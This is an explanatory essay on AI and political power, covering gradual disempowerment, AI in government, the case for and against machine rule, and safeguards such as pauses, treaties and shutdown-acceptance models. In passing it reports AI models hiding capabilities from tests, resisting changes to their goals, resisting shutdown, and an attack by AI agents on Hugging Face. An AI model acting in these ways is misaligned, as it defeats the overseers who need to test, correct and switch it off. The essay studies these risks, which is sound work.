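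In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks that the fear of losing control of AI distracts people from the older problem of "who controls those who control the AI". He argues that economic and political elites have always depended on other people's work. If AI ended that dependence, elites might reverse reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a basic income. AI companies might also gain a power that used to belong to workers, because denying a country the systems its economy ran on would be equivalent to calling a national strike. Carvalho presents these outcomes as extreme possibilities rather than forecasts.

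### Rule by nobody

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, responds to *The Intelligence Curse* by rejecting the assumption that people would control the AI. The commenter expects an AI able to automate the whole economy to be beyond anyone's control, so finds it hard to worry about lost jobs.

People could also lose control of the state even if every AI system followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues describe one possible outcome in which politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elections continue, but officials can check the systems' work only by using more AI.

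Suppose voters elect a party that promised to lower the retirement age. Its ministers ask an AI system whether the country can afford this. The answer is no, and nobody in the ministry can find a mistake in the reasoning. Five years later, voters elect another party that made the same promise, and it gets the same answer. The voters have changed the government twice without changing the policy, although nobody has seized power.

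This would not yet be a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. The ministers would still have some control if they could ask a different system and act on its advice. They would have much less if every available system gave the same answer and they no longer employed anyone who could work out an answer independently.

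### Why the remedies conflict

Measures to stop humans losing control of AI can help a small group take power. A government that feared losing control of its AI systems might install a central off-switch, license only a few developers and require the systems to obey every order. Anyone who captured that government would command the systems without resistance.

Measures to stop a small group from seizing power can make AI harder to control. If a government allowed many developers, competition would push them to supervise their AI less. The government might also require military AI to refuse illegal orders. Drones that refused to fire on peaceful protesters would protect democracy, but the same drones might wrongly judge an order to return to base to be illegal, and nobody could make them obey.

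Some measures should help against both dangers. Inspectors looking for secret loyalties in an AI system might also find goals its developers gave it by accident. But if one office both chooses the inspectors and decides what happens when they find something, a small group could capture that office too.

### Who decides when governments use AI?

Governments have already brought AI into policymaking. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to companies. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website. Rama promised it would keep corruption out of the contracts. However, the presidential decree on the new government made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Much of the power over a contract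 would in practice lie with the people who chose Diella's criteria and maintained its software.

The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its Cabinet from January 2026. An adviser has no vote, so the ministers keep formal authority. But RAND's work on agenda control suggests that a system without a vote can still influence a decision by choosing which options the ministers see.

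In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The draft included provisions he hadn't asked for, such as a deadline for replacing the meters. The council passed it unanimously. The councillors had full power to reject it, but he revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it.

In 2025 the British government used an AI tool called Consult for a narrower task, sorting more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials compared the results with their own, and ministers still decided what to do. But if the tool missed an unusual complaint, ministers might not hear about it, so it matters whether officials continue to read some of the responses themselves.

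People held the legal authority in each of these cases, and they could still have done the work without AI.

### Could democracy outlast the need for workers?

Retired people already live much as everyone might after full automation. Most no longer work, but they vote and receive an income, and governments try hard not to offend them. In most years since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent. If governments served only the people whose work they needed, they would have little reason to do this.

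Full automation might even give such voters more electoral power. Pensioners are a minority now, but people living on public payments would then be a large majority, and the owners of the machines would have few votes, however rich they were.

But pensioners also have allies whom people in an automated economy might lack. Workers support pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Many people also feel that pensioners earned their income by paying in for decades. And if a government illegally ordered a halt to pension payments, human officials might refuse to carry out the order.

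The calculation about the British elite can be extended to a country that is already a democracy. An elite that wanted to abolish democracy would also have to pay the cost of overthrowing it, *C*, so it would gain only if

*T* > (*p* × *L*) + *C*

With the earlier figures, democracy costs the elite £20 billion, and the risk of revolution under automated policing costs it £5 billion. Democracy survives if overthrowing it would cost more than £15 billion. Constitutions help by raising that cost. Some of the cost comes from the risk that soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, which AI could reduce. The rest includes foreign sanctions and resistance from other rich people who fear being the next victims. Many members of an elite would also refuse on principle to overthrow democracy.

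Courts can protect people with little economic power. An automated Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare payments. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. Lawyers could easily explain that mistake to a judge, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. It later agreed to refund the money.

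Citizens might find it much harder to challenge a decision that no person could understand. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could eventually write and interpret laws too complex for people to understand without AI. A court could still hear the case, but the judge might have to rely on one AI system to determine whether another system's decision broke the law.

Elections and courts also need someone to enforce their decisions. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because the police and the army will stop obeying him. If machines replaced soldiers and police officers, it would matter a great deal whether they obeyed the president personally or whoever lawfully held the office. Citizens would have more power to settle that question while the state still needed human soldiers and police officers.

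## Would it be a loss if machines governed better than people?

Suppose machines ran a country well. They kept the peace, cured diseases, prevented recessions and paid everyone a generous income. Citizens could no longer take power back, though few wanted to. Anyone who objected would have to object to the loss of control itself, since the machines did no other harm.

### The case for accepting machine rule

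The main reason to let the best decision-maker decide is that bad decisions kill people. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If driverless cars could prevent four-fifths of those deaths, laws that kept people at the wheel would cause almost a million deaths a year. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that some people in the AI industry apply this reasoning much more widely. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

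Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* opposes machine rule but concedes that the argument for it has some force. If robot surgeons were always better than human ones, it could become unethical to let people operate. If machines were also better in every other field, leaving people in charge might feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

The stakes in government are higher than in surgery, because one bad decision about a war or an epidemic can kill hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge has to say what human control is worth, and if a machine government would save 20,000 lives a year, human control has to be worth a great deal to justify keeping it.

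Individual citizens may also have little control to lose. In a country with 30 million voters, one vote almost never settles an election. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, adds that many people already live under decisions that strangers make in institutions that rarely consult the people affected. But voters together can remove a government, and they would lose that power under permanent machine rule.

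### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. He thinks this leaves open who should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know that her patient should stop drinking, but that doesn't give her the right to search his house for bottles.

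Governments, unlike doctors, enforce their decisions with police and prisons. Estlund argues that this power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by the best educated fails his test, because people could reasonably suspect that the educated share a bias whose harm outweighs the benefit of their knowledge. Citizens could suspect the same of machines, since training might have left them with an undetected bias or a hidden tendency to favor the company that built them.

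That suspicion would become less reasonable if the machines governed well for fifty years. Results also matter in Estlund's own theory, which requires democracy to make better decisions than random choice. His argument explains why superior machines would not automatically have authority, but it does not show that they could never acquire it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Machines that made better decisions than people would pass this test on almost everything. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if a computer would choose better.

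People have often felt the same way about governing their country. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American rule, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. The comparison with marriage is imperfect, though, because a bad government also harms people who would have accepted the better one.

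Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes Quezon's side. Mills had linked him to the case for handing over control by quoting an interview in which he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In his reply of 25 November 2026, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He notes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that legitimacy and self-determination should come first even if it is true, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

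Amodei distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views on automating such tasks. Castro notes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). A system that allocates hospital beds, orders drugs and manages waiting lists will end up making a good deal of health policy, even though nobody appointed it to govern.

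Voters might try to give machines authority by electing them. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks people do not mind machines making decisions as long as people have decided which ones. A referendum could settle that. But an ordinary election gives a government power for only a few years, after which people who have changed their minds or were previously too young to vote can make a new choice. A permanent transfer would deny that choice to everyone born later. *Obsolete* also describes "a world of difference" between individuals who hand over particular decisions and a few technologists who do so permanently for everyone.

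### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's reasoning to algorithms in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). An algocracy is a system in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. Danaher argues that good results are not enough to make such decisions legitimate, because people should also be able to understand the process and take part in it.

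An algorithm might allocate public housing more fairly than any official. But an official can tell a rejected applicant which rule he applied, and she can then dispute his reading of it or campaign to change it. If nobody can explain the algorithm's decision to her, she has nothing to dispute.

One response, which Danaher calls resistance, is to keep algorithms out of public decisions and accept worse results. Another, accommodation, is to help people keep up with them, through human reviewers, enhancement or AI assistants of their own. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value. The experiments on people who supervise machines support his doubts about reviewers.

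Danaher's complaint about understanding applies to human government too. Few people have read their country's tax laws, and a machine could keep answering questions about them for longer than any official would. Its explanation might still leave out the real reasons if they were too complicated for anyone to understand. Even an applicant who fully understood why the machine rejected her would have had no part in making the rules.

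### Who could correct a mistake?

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that who should rule matters less than how to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, democracy is valuable mainly because voters can undo their mistakes, even if they make many.

A competent ruler with slightly wrong aims could do harm for a long time before anyone recognised it. Suppose people in 1800 had permanently handed power to a machine built to follow the moral views of most European governments. It might have improved harvests and medicine enormously while protecting slavery and denying women the vote. A machine that learned its aims from the people of 2030 might likewise preserve mistakes that later generations would have corrected.

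Simple arithmetic shows how much the ability to reverse a handover could be worth. Suppose life under human government scores 100 a year. Under machines with the right aims it scores 150, and under machines with subtly wrong aims it scores 50. If *q* is the chance that the aims are wrong, a permanent handover does better than human government, on average, only when

150(1 − *q*) + 50*q* > 100

which means that *q* must be below 50 per cent. In a reversible handover, people restore human government after ten years if the machines' aims prove wrong. The table gives the average yearly score over a century.

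| Chance that the aims are wrong | Permanent handover | Reversible handover | Human government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 130 | 139 | 100 |
| 50 per cent | 100 | 122.5 | 100 |
| 80 per cent | 70 | 106 | 100 |

With these figures, a reversible handover is worth trying even if the machines' aims are probably wrong. The possibility of error is therefore a reason for people to keep the ability to take decisions back, but not necessarily to keep making them.

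To reverse the handover, people would have to notice the mistake within ten years and still know how to govern. Both are doubtful if they can no longer check the machines or have lost the skills to replace them. If nobody can tell when the machines are wrong, a reversible handover becomes permanent in practice.

Supporters of machine rule can reply that people also make irreversible mistakes. A human government might start a nuclear war, or a dictator with an automated army might rule forever. If such disasters are likely enough under human government, a permanent handover could be safer. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risks of either human government or a handover.

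### Trading control for wealth

In his October 2026 New York Times column "Would You Press This Button?", translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the journalist Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China by far the most powerful country in the world. China's science and industry would advance until Americans could barely understand what was happening. In return, Americans would be richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work, but they could never take back the control they had given up. Klein argues that hopeful visions of AI describe much the same trade, with AI in China's place.

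Many people who look forward to rule by AI might refuse to press the button, which suggests that they have not thought hard about what they would be giving up. But they might refuse only because they do not trust China's government to keep treating them well. To learn whether they value control for its own sake, Klein would have to specify that the government was certain to do so forever.

Klein thinks human control cannot be separated from human understanding. His father is a mathematician who studies how electrons move through disordered crystals. OpenAI's systems took an afternoon to solve two central problems in the field that had seemed completely out of reach. The two were among nearly 400 problems that the company addressed in more than 700 manuscripts published at once. His father wrote that he was glad, for the first time, to be retired.

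Fondacaro replies that few people understand MRI scanners, but society controls them through regulation, licensing and liability. As with the power grid, though, this control works because some people do understand the technology.

Fondacaro also points out that people can learn from superior machines. A study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years found that their decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. The programs still beat them, however. People who learned politics from machines might likewise become wiser than any previous generation and still make worse decisions than the machines.

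Some people expect machine rule without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes that much of the industry silently assumes human primacy will end. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, says that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, or might become less and less able to shape events. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

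The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls planning for such an outcome "handoverism". He opposes it, but the only less bad alternative he finds in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is not to build superintelligent AI at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* commits the company, in principle, to the same choice if it cannot build superintelligence without surrendering human control. On this view, keeping control would mean forgoing some of what a superintelligence would produce, including some cures. This again raises the concern that people might die because humans kept control.

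### A life in which nobody needs you

Losing useful work is different from losing control, though the two would probably happen together. Klein draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want struggle and recognition as well as comfort. He writes, in a line Fondacaro quotes, that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. People there would not need to work, and he argues that many leisure activities would lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise to stay healthy if a drug worked as well, or study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Robots might even look after children better than their parents did.

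Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to use only clubs to get a ball into a hole. Traditions and relationships might supply more demanding purposes, since a machine cannot keep someone else's promise to a dying friend.

His book mostly assumes that the problems of controlling AI and governing society have been solved, so it does not show that people could safely give up power. It does suggest that keeping control would not be enough to give people a purpose. Governing themselves might provide one, but if machines would govern better, people would be pursuing that purpose even though their mistakes could harm others.

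### Machines as successors

Some writers would accept machines replacing people as well as governing them. The roboticist Hans Moravec regards intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expects people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, as "their aged parents, silently fade away".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), said in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He has since argued that succession is inevitable because nobody can speak for all of humanity and order a halt, researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see those beings as their offspring and be proud of them.

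But an inevitable event can still be bad, as death usually is. The comparison with children also assumes that the machines would inherit something worth passing on. Children share their parents' capacity for love and suffering, whereas a machine might run a flourishing civilisation without being conscious.

Ball defends the opposite attitude, which he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that people are entitled to keep directing civilisation because they built it. The article objects that he never explains what makes human primacy valuable. His argument would also weaken with time, because machines would build most of what came later. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, gave a religious reason that will persuade only people who share his faith. In an interview that Mills cites, he said that God gave dominion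 over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

People may have a claim to govern themselves even if they are not special. A small country can refuse to be ruled by its neighbours without showing that it is better than they are. This argument supports people's right to run their own affairs, but not a right to decide everything that machines do elsewhere, especially if the machines are conscious and have interests of their own.

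Jakub Growiec argues that a superintelligence's rule would be good for people only if it pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. This is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The machine would also have to keep improving its understanding of that goal and never put its own control first. Growiec says that nobody knows how to build such a machine, and he cannot imagine a concrete path to one.

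He also suspects that keeping control is among people's deepest wishes, because he thinks people generally try to control as much of their surroundings as they can. He admits he cannot prove this. The evidence is mixed, since people also join armies and religious orders in which others make most of their decisions. But if he is right, a machine that faithfully served those wishes would have to give control back to people.

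### A catastrophe without deaths

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord count some futures as existential catastrophes even if nobody dies. Bostrom's definition covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of Earth-originating intelligent life's potential for desirable development. His examples include a world in which machines without consciousness replace people. But machines are also Earth-originating intelligence, so a future in which they ruled or replaced people might not count as a catastrophe under his definition if it were good enough.

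In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes inescapable dystopias, among them worlds that almost nobody wants but nobody can change. He also hopes for a "long reflection", during which humanity, once safe, would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. Permanent machine rule could end that process before people reached a conclusion, even if it made them comfortable.

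The best reply is that machines might reflect better than people and use the future more wisely. If only what the future contains matters, human control is useful only as a means to a good future. Ord's view requires confidence that people would use their freedom well, but it does not require control to be valuable in itself. Someone who thinks people are entitled to choose their own future would count permanent machine rule as a loss even if people would have chosen worse.

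### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many people would give machines a role in government, though their answers depend heavily on the question. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of British respondents and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed.

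In 2019 the university had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25 per cent were in favour. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the later question also involved removing some politicians, which may have raised support. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so most respondents had never talked to a capable AI system.

More recent American surveys show caution about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of respondents were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. About three-quarters wanted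 strong regulation.

None of these questions asked people to assume that machines would govern better. A survey could describe a machine government with an excellent record, then ask half the respondents whether they would accept it for five years and the other half whether they would accept it permanently. The difference between the two groups' answers would give some idea of how much people value being able to change their minds.

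## What could keep people in control, and would it hold?

A mine inspector can protect miners because she knows what makes a tunnel unsafe. If machines made better decisions than everyone, the people enforcing a safeguard would understand less than the machines they were trying to restrain. The most useful test of any proposed safeguard is therefore whether it would still work in that situation.

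### Building such machines later, or not at all

A ban on building such machines would not have to pass this test at first, because people would enforce it only against other people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing it. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

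The difficulty would return when somebody proposed lifting the ban. Experts would have to judge whether they could control a machine more capable than they were, and persuasive AI systems could help create public support for lifting it. A long ban might also become harder to enforce. If better methods halved every year the computing power needed for a dangerous system, a project that now required a giant data centre would need about a thousandth of that power after ten years, and inspectors would have far more places to watch.

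Many people in the industry want the means to slow down rather than a ban. In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was published, signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control that pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

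Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, had already described one way to organise a slowdown. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer and others would pause some of their work until they had made it safe enough to resume. This depends on tests that reveal what a model can do, and a dangerous model might pass if it recognised the test and had a reason to hide its abilities.

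Dario Amodei also wants companies to slow down without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

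Delaying AI would only postpone the point at which machines overtake people, so it helps only if people use the time to build lasting safeguards. Limiting the pace of development could do more if it kept AI from advancing beyond what evaluators can check, but every serious developer would have to obey the limit. Checking is already difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

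### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*) objects that no public authority receives reports under the accord or can punish a company that breaks it.

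In September, senior US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

After Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Trump told other leaders at the same summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates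 'AI For All'*, 2026).

None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become. The military one limits what people may let it decide.

### Reserving decisions for people

A rule that reserves a decision for people can work even if machines would decide better, because its supporters accept some worse decisions to keep control. The United States and China took this approach to nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them.

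Keeping people in charge of important decisions puts a country at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals don't do the same. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
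| **A automates** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A does better by automating whatever B does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if B keeps people in charge, and 6 rather than 4 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 6, although each would get 10 if both kept people in charge. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a similar problem, since none can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

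A treaty could change the numbers. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the penalty is worth *F*, a country that expects its rival to comply will also comply when

*q* × *F* > 2

With a penalty of 5, inspectors have to catch more than 40 per cent of cheats. They can count missiles by satellite, but it's much harder to tell whether the officer who authorised a strike decided for himself. He might be present for every launch and still do whatever the machine advised. As machines made more of the decision, *q*, the chance of catching a cheat, would fall.

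The reward for cheating might also grow. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), slow human decisions hold back the whole economy. It grows by 1.75 per cent a year with people in charge and, on an optimistic assumption, by 30 per cent a year after AI takes over. Over twenty years, the economy would become 1.4 times as large under people and about 190 times as large under AI. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would forgo that growth for long.

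But the numbers in the table apply only if the country that automates benefits from its machines. If its leaders expected to lose control of them too, automating alone might be worth only 8 to that country. A would then do better to keep people in charge whenever it thought B was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The countries would need to trust each other, and they could build that trust through mutual reassurance. Evidence that automation endangers whoever tries it may therefore help an agreement more than harsher penalties would. Amodei says the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was one of two things that convinced him the industry had to slow down.

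Within one country, a court can enforce such a rule against everyone, and it can examine whether the person whose name is on a decision actually made it. European data protection law restricts the use of software alone to make important decisions about people. In 2023 the European Union's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A judge would find it harder to apply that principle to a minister who followed a machine's advice because she believed it was right.

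Reserving decisions for people would probably worsen outcomes least where the decisions are about goals, such as how much a carbon tax should favour future generations, because machines have no clear advantage there. Legislators would still depend on machines to predict the effects of each choice.

### Machines that want people to stay in charge

Another approach is to build machines that help people keep control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed making machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to would be evidence that it was about to do something bad.

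A simple calculation, based on a model that Russell and colleagues published in 2017, shows how much this reason depends on the person's judgment. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being good and gaining 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad and losing 10. If it acts without asking, it gains 2 points on average. If it asks somebody who always judges plans correctly, it gains 6 on average, because she blocks every bad plan. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, it gains 3. If she is right less than 60 per cent of the time, it gains more by not asking.

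When a good plan gains as much as a bad one costs, and the machine thinks its plan is more likely good than bad, it has a reason to ask only if

*h* > *p*

Here *h* is the chance that the person judges the plan correctly, and *p* is the chance that the machine's plan is good. The reason disappears once the machine becomes the better judge, which is when people would need it most.

The machine would therefore have to value human control for its own sake and accept worse results to preserve it. Such a machine could pass the test, since it would restrain itself and nobody would have to outwit it. But developers would have to instil this value correctly, and it would have to last. Growiec and Prettner point out that a machine normally has a reason to resist changes to its goals, since it would no longer pursue the old ones afterwards. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers observed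 this kind of resistance in Anthropic's Claude. They also stress that a machine's goals could shift if it rewrites itself or builds a successor.

A machine built solely to promote human welfare would still need a definition of it. Growiec and Prettner compare three standard ones. A machine that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it might keep the population small, by birth control or by killing people. If it maximised the welfare of whoever was worst off, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. So even if developers succeeded in building a machine that served humanity, its actions could horrify many people.

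AI systems that each work as intended might still produce a bad economy. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose ten firms in an isolated town sell their services only to the workers they employ, who spend their wages equally among the firms. Each firm pays £100,000 a year in wages, and machines could do the work for £20,000. If one owner automates, she saves £80,000 and loses only £10,000 in sales, so an AI adviser that serves her perfectly will recommend it. If all ten owners follow this advice, each saves £80,000 but loses £100,000 in sales, so every owner is £20,000 a year worse off and the workers have lost their jobs.

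The owners could avoid this with a joint agreement, which AI might make easier to negotiate. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving every citizen a software agent that would learn her views and vote on her behalf. Agents like these could read every bill and bargain as fast as the machines running the economy, which no human representative could do.

AI agents that act for individual people would have to predict what their clients wanted, which AI still does poorly. An agent might also lead its client into a deal that she could not tell was bad. Wealthy people might buy better agents. Competition between many independently built agents would make it harder for any one of them to mislead everyone, but a citizen who followed her agent's advice on every vote would still be leaving her decisions to a machine.

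### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid economic growth could hide a loss of human control, and they call for research on how to estimate that loss. National output would be a poor measure, because it could rise even if almost all the activity served machines.

The measures of human influence available by 2026 cover only parts of the problem. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and the override rates RAND's researchers propose tracking, can show how much influence people have within a company or institution, but not over a whole society.

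Such measures can also stop working once people rely on them. Growiec and Prettner cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If a ministry rewarded officials for overriding machines, they would improve their figures by rejecting some good advice.

A drill would be harder to fake. An institution could switch off its AI for a day and see whether its staff could still do the essential work. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The officers only had to navigate well enough to bring the ship home, even if a satellite would do it better. A hospital or a tax office could set a similar standard for working without AI.

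This is close to Samuel Butler's test of whether people could still manage without their machines, and people could apply it even if the machines made better decisions. A drill would also preserve some of the skills it measured. But it would take time and money, and managers would be tempted to make it easier each year. A government could guard against that by deciding in advance what must happen after a failure, such as hiring more people or giving the machines less to do.

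Measures like these might still not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### When people would have to act

Growiec and Prettner argue that people must solve alignment before AI takes over, because an AI that controlled important decisions would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Timing matters for political safeguards too, because people have more power to secure them while employers and governments still need human workers and soldiers.

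Governments would need to start negotiating a treaty well before AI overtakes people. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If AI overtook people in fifteen years and a treaty took ten years to negotiate, governments would have to start within five years.

Acting early is also risky, because people may write rules for a technology they do not yet understand. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It did not free light motor cars from the strictest limits until 1896. A bad rule about AI could last much longer if lawmakers deliberately made it hard to repeal.

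An easily repealed rule has the opposite weakness, since persuasive machines, or the companies that own them, might talk people into giving it up. One compromise is to make permissions temporary. A law could let machines run the power grid for five years, after which control would return to people unless parliament renewed the permission. This would give legislators a chance to correct mistakes. The arrangement would fail if nobody could still run the grid without the machines, which regular drills would help prevent.

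### How much is prevention worth?

The title of Growiec and Prettner's paper refers to the probability of "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They calculate it as

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period, *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are bad from the start. If its goals start out good, *p*₄ is the chance that they later go wrong and the AI does not correct them. If these chances were 80, 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the probability of doom would be about 18 per cent.

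Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In their main calculation, they again compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year with growth of 30 per cent a year after a takeover, and they discount future welfare by 3 per cent a year. They assume that if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and welfare falls to zero.

The answer depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit, but if θ is 2, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

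| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of immediate extinction worth taking | 45 per cent | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of yearly consumption worth giving up to remove a 10 per cent risk | 87.5 per cent | Almost all |

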